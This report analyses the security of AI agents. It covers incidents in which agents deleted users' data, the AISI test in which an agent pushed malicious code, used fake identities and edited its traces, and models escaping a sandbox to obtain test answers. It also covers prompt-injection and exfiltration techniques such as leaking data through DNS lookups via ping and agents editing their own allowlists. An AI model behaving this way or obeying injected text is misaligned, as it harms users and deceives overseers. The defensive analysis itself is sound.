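If an agent's logins can delete a backup, one mistake can destroy both the backup and the original data. Grigorev and Crane each lost their backups in the same operation as the original data, and each recovered because the hosting company had a copy that its customer could not see. In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who had asked it to renumber pages. According to Cross, he got the files back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

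Well-known cases may make recovery seem more likely than it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems. Among the reports that made clear whether the data could be recovered, 23% described total loss and 17% partial loss, such as the loss of work not yet saved to the project's history. In 42% of all the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. These figures include deliberate exploits as well as accidents.

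### Counting the accidents

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 188 incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 in which AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data-security vendor that sells a product for controlling agents and so has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

They started with 7,246 public records from incident databases, news reports and online forums. Claude Opus 4.7 filtered and grouped the records, and the researchers then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, including the 188 with no attacker. The sorting may be unreliable. The incidents in their three categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. Some involve robotaxis, and one is a customer database that a company, rather than an agent, left open to the public. Three cases of runaway spending each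 cost $47,000, which might be a coincidence or one story counted three times. They also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Railway reports a full recovery.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. Use of coding agents grew quickly over the same period, so the rise does not prove that each task became riskier. Deleted databases also attract more attention than leaked passwords, which a company may fix quietly or never notice. The researchers expect that leaks are badly under-reported.

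*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines 547 incidents that users reported on GitHub and rates about 60% of them as high or critical severity. About 31% involved data loss. But few people file a report when an agent causes minor damage, so the collection over-represents serious incidents.

One count that doesn't come from a vendor is in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The paper gathers publicly available evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not want. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute funded the research, which found nearly 700 cases. These include chatbots that ignored instructions or deceived people, so the total covers much more than destroyed data.

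*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), whose project page is on the site of the security company Enkrypt AI, contains 487 records. Unlike many other lists, it separates harm that someone suffered from harm that researchers showed to be possible. The first group includes an incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025. An email attack on Microsoft's Copilot is in the second group because nobody documented a customer who lost data to it.

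None of these collections records how many tasks went well, so none can give a rate. A benchmark can give one for its own tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents on harmless work and looked at what else they changed. On file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. On system tasks, up to 79% of runs left behind test or draft scripts that nobody had requested. These are the highest rates, not averages, and a stray script is only a nuisance. But they suggest that overstepping is common even when the agent appears to have finished the job correctly.

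### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caused a more alarming incident when it set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

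In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub and found a real open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly objected, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete the challenge.

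AISI had made this behaviour much easier than usual. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs as they happened. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. But in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed, so these mistakes are only part of the explanation.

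Agents overstepped in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this figure is almost no guide to how often an agent that sorts files or fixes code would do so. The conditions were permissive, the task itself was hacking, and the models behaved very differently from one another. If GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one of the ten runs, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43, or about 21%, and the five other models never did. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agents treated their targets as real rather than as part of the test.

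The agent on the example laptop shares one of the conditions, open internet access. Unless the developer limits the agent, it can open accounts, send messages and submit code to strangers.

Experts disagree about how surprising the incident was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that an AI system asked to hack did what it was asked, and that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it. Willison likewise calls the attacks unsurprising, given the open internet and the missing filters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers have taken useful but unauthorised routes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists other incidents from that summer, including one where OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI platform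 Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Mitchell is right about the setting, but her explanation works less well for the fake identities, because a person hired to test a simulated network would know that deceiving a stranger was outside the job.

### Faulty program, employee or untrusted component?

A threat model usually begins with an adversary, but none of these incidents had one. An analyst therefore has to decide what kind of thing the agent is, which affects where they look for danger.

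Analysts who treat the agent as a *faulty program* will look for wrong targets, stale information, repeated actions and irreversible steps, much as safety engineers do in a hazard analysis. In Grigorev's case, an analyst who asked what would happen if Terraform had the wrong state file could have predicted the deletion and moved the backups elsewhere.

It works less well for PocketOS. A faulty script might delete the wrong volume, but it would not look through unrelated files for a new token when it had a login problem. Analysts who list a program's functions and ask how each could fail will miss a route the agent puts together during the task. They may also expect a fix to be permanent. A programmer can remove a delete function, but a written rule against deleting things is, as Crane puts it, "advisory, not enforcing".

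Treating the agent as an employee draws attention to the decisions it makes on its own. Malwarebytes' *OpenClaw* (2026) compares the assistant to an over-eager intern, and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), part of a series promoting the company's own product, calls agents "AI insiders". An analyst who imagines a careless employee asks which shortcuts they might take to finish a job, whether they have more access than the job needs, and who checks their work before it becomes permanent. Asking these questions would probably have led an analyst to the PocketOS token.

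But agents fail in ways that people rarely do. A human assistant told to wait for approval would not forget because the inbox was large, and would normally stop when the boss shouted. Abdelwahab similarly notes that any engineer understands the difference between testing and production systems, but an agent may get it wrong. Companies also watch for disloyal employees by looking for motives and unusual account activity. The AISI agent had no grudge and was not working for a rival. And when an agent uses its owner's account, the activity log may not show which of them acted.

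Comparing an agent to an employee also confuses the question of responsibility. The Financial Times reported that AWS had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Nolan notes that Amazon called it "user error". In Ahmed (2026), *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, the researcher Kate Crawford uses "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming the algorithm. Amazon instead blamed a person, but threat modellers need to explain why one person's mistake could do so much damage.

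An analyst can also treat the agent as an *untrusted component* and assume nothing about its competence or intentions. AISI concludes from its own incident that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits. The analyst lists the actions the agent's permissions allow and asks what outside the agent would prevent or reverse each one. A token that can delete a live database is then a problem wherever it is stored, whether the agent uses it by mistake, to finish a task or because of an attacker's web page.

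This approach doesn't show which harms are likely. With full user permissions, the list of possible harms runs from deleting the photo library to resigning by email. The approach also does little about harm within the permitted task. Yue wanted an agent that could eventually archive and delete emails, so it needed the access that it misused. An outside check could have held each deletion until she approved it, but only if someone had recognised that her instruction needed enforcing. Wrong content is even harder to catch this way, because an agent can produce it without touching anything it shouldn't. Halamish and Tokarev list 23 cases of silent damage, such as invented records and tests that falsely appeared to pass.

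For severe and irreversible harm, assuming nothing is the best starting point, because no available count can establish that such harm is rare enough to ignore. The other two views then help decide what to fix first. On the example laptop, the developer would first find every token the agent can read, check what each one allows it to delete, and keep a backup that it can't reach with any of them. They could then look at ordinary mistakes, which are likely to be far more common, such as an agent cleaning up the wrong copy of a repository.

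## How does the attack surface grow as the agent can reach more?

Suppose the developer connects the agent on the example laptop to their work mail so that it can sort messages and draft replies. Anyone who knows the address can now put text in front of the agent, and the agent gains access to years of private correspondence and a new way to send data out. The added exposure looks small if one counts tools, since mail is just one more beside the shell and the browser, but it can look much larger if one counts the possible senders, the private data and the new outbound channel.

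### Measuring an attack surface

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a way to measure attack surfaces in the 2000s. They wanted to compare similar programs, such as two mail servers, to see which gave attackers more to work with. Their method starts with a program's entry points, where data comes in from outside, and its exit points, where data goes out. From these, the analyst lists three kinds of resources an attacker could use: methods (the program's functions), channels (such as network connections) and data (such as files that outsiders can alter).

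Each resource gets a weight, which is its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. A function that runs with administrator rights has more damage potential than one with an ordinary user's rights. A function that anyone on the internet can call takes less effort to attack than one behind a login. If a function has a damage potential of 4 and an effort of 1, it adds 4 to the total, and putting it behind a login that doubles the effort reduces this to 2. The measurement consists of three sums, one per heading:

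(Σ d/e over methods, Σ d/e over channels, Σ d/e over data)

Here d is damage potential and e is effort. Analysts choose the numbers by judgement, so the totals are useful mainly for comparing programs scored in the same way.

The method assumes that an analyst can weight each resource separately. That is reasonable for an ordinary program, where separate functions display web pages and run commands, and a stranger who writes a page can reach only the display function unless there is a bug. An agent has no such separation, because any text it reads can redirect its actions. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that use tools, makes this point. A web page's damage potential is therefore roughly that of everything the agent can do, and the attack takes little effort because anyone can publish a page.

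Adding a tool therefore changes the weights of existing entry points. If an agent reads n sources, each of which can trigger any of its tools, and the tools have a combined damage potential of D, the sources contribute n × D/e to the total. Connecting a mail tool increases D for every web page the agent was already reading. The sources also become harder to list, because an agent reads text that other programs skip, such as comments in source code, which a compiler ignores.

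### The lethal trifecta

Few people will do this calculation before connecting their mail to an agent. Willison (2025) offers a much quicker test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, which is to check whether an agent can read private data, whether it takes in text from people the user has no reason to trust, and whether it can send anything out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data.

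A single tool can give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues, which any stranger can file, open private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had read. More often, the user creates this combination by connecting several products. Willison notes that vendors usually fix reported thefts by closing the outward channel in their own product, but they can't close a channel in somebody else's tool.

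Under this test, an agent may have any two of the three properties. For example, it may read strangers' web pages and the user's tax returns if it has no way to send anything out. Willison thinks outward communication is generally the easiest property to remove, and in June 2026 he welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says injected text can still reach the model in this mode and make its answers wrong.

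Outward channels are easy to overlook, though. Willison's blog page *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes several products whose developers had restricted them and missed one:

- Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved web domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data in the image requests.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only listed domains, including Anthropic's own. An attacker could supply their own Anthropic key and have the agent upload the victim's files to the attacker's account.
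- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail without approval only to its own user. Images in that mail could leak data when the user opened it.

The three outward channels on the example laptop are therefore a minimum. A careful search would probably find more.

The trifecta covers only data theft. If a web page leads the agent to delete the company's source code, the attacker doesn't need an outward channel, so an agent that passes the test could still delete the code.

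### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to include destruction. The rule says that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

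"Changing state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each permitted pair:

| Pair | Agent | How its designers limit the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it has composed itself |
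| A and C | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms | Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes live company systems | It reads only material from approved authors |

An agent may also change which two capabilities it has during a session. It could start with the ability to read untrusted web pages and communicate externally, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because text from the web is still in the prompt.

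Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule because it covers harms that his own test leaves out. But in an online discussion of the article, posting as simonw, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm, such as posting junk in other people's projects, if a stranger controls what it changes. The objection matters most for sandboxed agents. An agent with its user's full permissions nearly always has property B as well, so the rule already requires supervision.

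Meta expressly leaves out accidents, which is a more serious gap for such an agent. An agent limited to B and C could have deleted either Grigorev's course database or PocketOS's customer database, because neither deletion required text from a stranger.

### Counting the paths on the laptop

By either test, the agent on the example laptop was unsafe to leave unsupervised before the developer connected mail, and it is unsafe afterwards. A yes-or-no test can't show how much worse it has become. Counting leak paths gives a rough idea. The agent reads three untrusted sources, opens four private stores and uses three outward channels. If any source can combine with any store and any channel, there are

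3 × 4 × 3 = 36

leak paths. Mail adds one of each, because incoming messages are a source, the archive is a store and outgoing messages are a channel. The count becomes

4 × 5 × 4 = 80.

The developer has extended the list from ten items to thirteen and more than doubled the number of paths. Of the 44 new paths, only one uses mail for every step. The other 43 combine mail with something already on the laptop. For example, an email could lead the agent to read the company's source code and push it to a public repository, even though the mail tool has no access to code.

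These paths are only possible routes, and some may be useless to a particular attacker. For example, a stranger who plants text on a web page may have no way to read the agent's chat replies, which go to the developer's colleagues. Going from 36 paths to 80 also doesn't make theft 2.2 times as likely, because many paths depend on the same weakness in the model and so tend to fail or succeed together.

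People often say that an agent's attack surface grows as a product rather than a sum. For this to be exactly true, every combination has to work. It is close to true on the laptop because all the text ends up in one prompt and all the tools use one account, so nothing keeps a given source away from a given store. A harness that blocked some combinations would break the multiplication. It also matters which harm one is counting:

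| Harm | What it requires | Routes before mail | Routes after mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage | A store | 4 | 5 |
| Sabotage by an outsider | A source and a store | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Theft by an outsider | A source, a store and a channel | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 |

The number of possible accidents grows as a sum, since the agent can damage a store without anyone else's help. The number of theft routes grows as the product of the number of sources, stores and channels. The value of what a thief can take grows more slowly. After the developer connects mail, there are 16 ways to steal the keys (four sources times four channels), but a thief who uses all 16 still gets only one set of keys.

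The product is therefore a good measure of how much there is to check. Li and colleagues also observe that the number of possible chains of action increases with each added tool or connector, and that errors spread faster through them. Testing each tool separately does not catch problems that arise when the agent combines them. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a database tool cleared for confidential data and a planning tool cleared only for internal data. Each works correctly alone, but the agent can carry confidential records from the database tool to the planning tool.

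The trifecta also works as a test because the three numbers are multiplied, so the product is zero if any of them is zero. Removing all four channels therefore eliminates every leak path, whereas removing only one leaves 60.

### Repeated exposure

A path has to meet a hostile piece of text before it does any harm, and an agent reads new text all day. Suppose that each hostile item has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n items succeeds is

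1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1% and the agent reads 100 hostile items, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

It might take an agent a long time to read 100 hostile items, because most web pages and emails contain no attack. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, cites a Google study that found injected instructions on public web pages, ranging from pranks to attempted data theft. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. We can't tell from a growth rate how common they are, but an agent connected to email will probably reach 100 sooner, since an attacker can send it messages directly instead of hoping that it visits a page.

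*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives better figures for p, from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To count as successful, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no hint of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably do worse with a single message. Concealment makes repeated exposure more dangerous, because a user who doesn't notice the first success has no reason to stop the agent.

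Newer models resist attacks better, though not all equally well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more results from the outside evaluation in which no attack beat auto mode. With approval checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the three models Anthropic names. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. The evaluators had written the attacks to beat an older Claude model, and they tested without the safeguards in either company's browser extensions.

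Here is what the formula gives for some of these rates:

| Success rate per hostile item | After 10 items | After 100 items | After 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (latest Claude models, no approval checks) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review) | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

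The table shows why a success rate that sounds reassuring for one email is less reassuring over a year of them. It is not a forecast, though, because real attempts are not independent, and while most attacks fail, a few work much of the time. If attempts were independent, an attack that had worked once against Claude Opus 4.5 would have about a 0.5% chance of working again. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again, even on the more robust Claude and GPT models.

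Attackers also reuse attacks that work. In the competition, one template presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With only small changes of wording, it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant produced all 63 successful versions.

The risk can be higher or lower when attempts aren't independent. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 attempts, ten for each of 72 scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that all 42 came from five scenarios, which worked 84% of the time, and that the other 67 never worked. An agent that received 100 copies of one attack, chosen at random from the 72, would have about a 7% chance of falling for it, compared with 99.8% if the attempts were independent. An attacker who knew which five worked would have an 84% chance with the first email. The average is the same in both cases, so anyone deciding how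 much mail to let an agent read would also want to know how the successes were distributed.

Even a rate of zero has this problem. All 72 scenarios failed, but they did not include Rehberger's attack on auto mode, so the result gave no warning of it.

### Access that leads to more access

The leak-path count includes the mailbox as only one of five stores. This understates its importance, because many online services let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the agent and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. The attacker can request a reset from any service where the user has an account and wait for the link, even if the user never connected that service to the agent or has forgotten the account.

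An agent can use one tool in a way that prepares an attack through another, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls a cross-tool pivot. In one of its examples, a deceptive message sent through a communication tool obtains login details, which the attacker then uses with a cloud tool. Similarly, Microsoft's OneDrive can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who gets an agent to leak one short link can fetch the whole file.

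An agent can also pivot without an attacker, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found. Nobody would have listed the file containing that token as a connection to the hosting company.

### Attacks that wait in memory

Meta's rule applies within a session, but memory carries text from one session to the next. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday without access to private data, and on Tuesday opens private files without reading anything from strangers. Each session has only two of the three properties, so the developer has followed the rule. But if the agent saves a note on Monday that an attacker's page has influenced, and reads that note on Tuesday, the second session also has untrusted input. *PACE* similarly notes that monitoring a single turn can miss an attack because the source and the harmful action may fall in different turns.

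Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes persistent memory as a fourth element of the trifecta. The security company describes an attacker who delivers an instruction in harmless-looking fragments, which the agent stores separately and later combines. The company sells products for such problems and does not demonstrate the attack on OpenClaw. It more specifically criticises OpenClaw for storing user commands, web content and the output of skills in the same way, as of early 2026, with no record of how far to trust each and no expiry date.

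Theft is possible without memory, so memory is better treated as a way for sources to accumulate than as a fourth factor in the multiplication. If an agent reads 20 outside items a day and keeps notes on them, after 50 working days it could start a session with notes influenced by up to 1,000 items. Most of those items would be harmless, and the agent would have discarded many, but the developer could no longer work out the agent's exposure from what it reads that day.

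### Attacks that pass between agents

The developer might separate the risks between two agents. One browses the web and reads repositories and chat messages, but has no access to private stores. The other has the four private stores and the three outward channels, but reads nothing from strangers. Neither has a leak path on its own, because each lacks at least one ingredient. But if the second agent reads the first one's notes, those notes can carry text from strangers, which restores all 36 paths.

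Li and colleagues call this implicit delegation, in which one agent triggers another's actions without a clear chain of authorisation. Agents often exchange results through shared folders or memory, so an agent with few permissions can get a more privileged agent to do something the first could not do itself. It may be hard to establish which agent was responsible, because the decision is spread across several agents and the files they exchanged.

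The consequences of an injection depend on how far the injected text travels. McKerchar distinguishes injections that end with the session, persist in one agent's memory, pass to another agent in a message, or enter a store that many agents read. Text in a shared store can reach agents in systems the original owner doesn't control. A defender can inspect the text at each handover before it goes further.

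Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, that the risks of a group of agents do not follow linearly from those of its members. They present this as a principle for organising known threats, not a measured result. The two agents on the laptop are a simple example. Neither has a leak path on its own, but together they have 36. A shared folder is enough to create these paths, without any complicated group behaviour.

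### Working out the blast radius

The leak-path count covers only what the developer connected, but the agent could also damage things it can reach through those connections. One way to find them all is to draw a *reachability graph*, a map with an arrow from one thing to another wherever control of the first gives access to the second. The developer follows the arrows from the agent until they lead to nothing new, and everything along the way is in the blast radius.

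Suppose the company's code server automatically publishes accepted code to its website, and the developer keeps backups in a cloud storage account. The graph then looks like this:

| From | To | Why there is an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Documents, source code, keys and tokens, browser sessions | The developer's account can open them |
| Keys and tokens | Code server | The server accepts the token |
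| Code server | Company website | The server publishes accepted code |
| Agent | Mailbox | The developer connected it |
| Mailbox | Cloud storage account | The service sends password-reset links by email |
| Cloud storage account | Backups | The developer keeps them there |

The mail connection increases the number of things the agent can reach from six (the four private stores, the code server and the website) to nine. One of the three additions is the backup that was supposed to limit the damage to the other eight. The developer may have thought of mail as a risk to their correspondence without realising that it also exposed their backups.

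The graph depends on details that a list of tools doesn't include. If the developer already reads mail in a browser that the agent can operate, the graph had an arrow to the mailbox before anyone connected the mail tool. An arrow to the bank may exist only while the developer is logged in, because a new login needs a code from their phone. The developer should also label each arrow with what it allows, because a token that can only read code puts the code at risk of theft but not deletion.

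This gives the largest possible blast radius, before any safeguards. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes three quantities. The *reachable surface* is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with security controls in force. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another person or system has to make an independent decision.

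From the laptop, the agent can reach the website. If a colleague has to accept every code change, the agent can only propose changes by that route. That review doesn't protect the source code, which the agent has already read. OpenAI notes that when an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval before sending doesn't undo the reading of sensitive records, and the agent may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. Even if the developer approves every outgoing email, the agent can still put a token in a web request.

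## Is this the familiar risk of running untested code, or a new kind of risk?

An AI agent and an ordinary malicious program can do the same damage if both run under the developer's account. Either can read the private keys, delete the documents or send the company's source code to a stranger, because the operating system applies the same checks to both. People disagree about how the damage happens and whether precautions that work for ordinary programs also work for agents.

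The risk is partly familiar and partly new. Much of what people call new about agents appeared earlier in web browsers, phone apps, scripts or trading algorithms. Two differences have no good precedent in ordinary software. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model keep instructions separate from data, and reading a model's code doesn't show whether it will behave in use as it did in testing.

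### The case that it is familiar

Microsoft's security researchers put this view most bluntly in a February 2026 article, advising companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". OpenClaw downloads skills from strangers and runs them with whatever logins it holds, so installing a skill is "basically installing privileged code". Security teams have long handled such code by keeping it away from anything valuable, giving it its own logins, watching it, and expecting to wipe the machine and start again.

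Comparing agents to untrusted code is harsher than comparing them to untested code. Developers routinely run untested code on their own laptops, but most security teams forbid running untrusted code with one's own logins. Microsoft accordingly says that OpenClaw does not belong on a standard personal or work computer. Someone can therefore believe that agents pose no new kind of risk and still think most people shouldn't run one.

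Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security products, gives the historical argument in *AI Injection Attacks*, on his blog text/plain. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, a design called the von Neumann architecture. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the processor runs some of it as code. Web pages also mix text and scripts in one file, which led to *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker gets a script into a page on a trusted site and the visitor's browser runs it with that site's authority.

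Engineers protected processors with a no-execute feature that marks areas of memory as data only, and browsers with Content Security Policy, which lets a site specify which scripts may run. Lawrence puts prompt injection under the same heading, "Nothing New Under the Sun", but says he doesn't know enough about language models to judge whether anyone could build one that keeps instructions and data apart. His history shows that the problem is old, but not whether a similar solution would work for language models.

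The security firm Trail of Bits found the same resemblance by attacking several browsers with built-in agents. It does not name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. In one attack from the firm's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the user asks for a summary of a page. Text planted on the page instructs the agent to open another site where the user is logged in, find a name and request a web address containing that name. This closely matches *cross-site request forgery*, an older attack in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's login cookie attached.

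Because the attacks are old, Trail of Bits proposes extending an old defence, the same-origin policy. The browser would keep a list of the sites whose content has entered the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests to any site. If it contained one site, the agent could send requests only to that site. If it contained several, the agent could send no requests, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model.

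The rule would have stopped the attack in which a web page about a build error led the agent to leak a token, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing its job. Trail of Bits treats a web search as content from several sites, so after searching for the error message, the agent could not have opened any of the results.

### Eleven attacks and five old principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, is the most systematic argument on this side. The researchers want to treat the model as an operating system treats a process, as something that may misbehave, and to enforce security rules outside it. To show that established principles apply, they examine eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code and mark which of five principles each one violated:

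| Principle | What it requires | Attacks marked, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the parts that enforce the rules | 2 |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes a check, with no way around it | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Secrets do not reach places that should not have them, even indirectly | 11 |
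| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread prompts or choose bad settings | 2 |

The written case studies mention a few violations that the table leaves out, so the smaller counts are approximate.

One of the attacks stole API keys from users of Claude Code through `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran `ping` without asking. To ping a domain name, the computer first has to look up its address, and the lookup request can reach a server run by the domain's owner. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read an API key and ping a name that contained it, and the attacker read the key from the lookup request.

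The researchers classify this as a failure of least privilege, because the agent did not need to be able to run every shell command with arbitrary arguments, and of secure information flow, because a secret reached a stranger's domain. Attackers were using DNS lookups to smuggle out data long before AI agents existed. A firewall engineer in 2005 would have recognised the technique and probably objected to `ping` being on the list.

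In another case, the coding agent Amp kept its list of pre-approved commands in a settings file that the agent could edit. An injected prompt led the agent to add a malicious command to the list, and Amp then ran that command without asking. This violates tamper resistance and resembles privilege escalation, in which an attacker changes a system's settings to gain more access. The remedy is to stop the agent from changing the file, which requires no understanding of language models. This is harder on the example laptop, because an agent with full user permissions can change any file the developer can. The settings would have to be stored where the developer's own account cannot write.

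The researchers call the eleven attacks representative, but ten come from Johann Rehberger's blog, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations. None of the case studies names a victim. The sample therefore mostly shows what one very good attacker looks for.

It also matters that all eleven attacks violate secure information flow. The usual way to enforce that principle is to label each piece of data with its source and carry the labels along as a program uses the data. An ordinary program copies particular values from one place to another, so the labels can stay precise. A language model mixes everything it reads. If it reads items with labels L₁ to Lₙ, the only safe assumption is that everything it writes afterwards has the label

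L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ.

Once the laptop's agent has read a web page and a file of keys, even the reply "the build works now" is labelled both secret and influenced by a stranger. A rule strict enough to stop the keys from leaking would also block this reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and lists it as an open research problem. So the one principle that covers every attack cannot yet be enforced precisely for a language model.

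The principles do work for diagnosing failures, including those that involve no outsider. In the summer incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to pass messages to one another and to make unauthorised internet requests. The researchers identify failures of complete mediation, information flow and least privilege. An engineer could have fixed the flaw behind these failures, which was a shared service that let agents write data and would fetch things on their behalf.

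### The case that it is new

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief describes advanced agents as "a qualitative shift in how software operates" and says they pose a new class of security challenges that existing cybersecurity frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first released in 2014, were not designed to address. But the brief attributes hard-to-predict failures to the model and the harness, and says conventional controls suit the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a letter the Forum sent to NIST in March, makes the same distinction and describes prompt injection as currently unsolved.

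Perplexity's reply to NIST contains the fullest argument that this is a new kind of risk. Li and colleagues describe language models as a new layer of computing in which text acts as code. The model's own output may also steer it, so nobody knows what input will control the agent until it is running. They add that agents construct their own workflows instead of following a developer's, which makes it harder to list the bad states a system could get into or to prove that it avoids them. In their view, existing controls suit software with a narrow and mostly predictable job.

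Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, argue in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that weaknesses in a model are harder to fix than faults in ordinary software, because a model's behaviour is spread across billions of parameters. An engineer can trace a software fault to particular lines, change them and confirm the fix by testing, whereas retraining a model may remove one version of a weakness and leave others. They conclude that organisations now have to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), another think tank that replied to NIST, attributes the difference to autonomous action rather than to the model itself.

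All these replies answered NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in January. In May, NIST published an overview of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents present new threats and that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

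The agreement that these risks are new is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wording of the request encouraged that answer. The request set aside risks that agents share with other software, and its first question was which threats are "unique" to agents. Few organisations that choose to answer such a question will say there are none.

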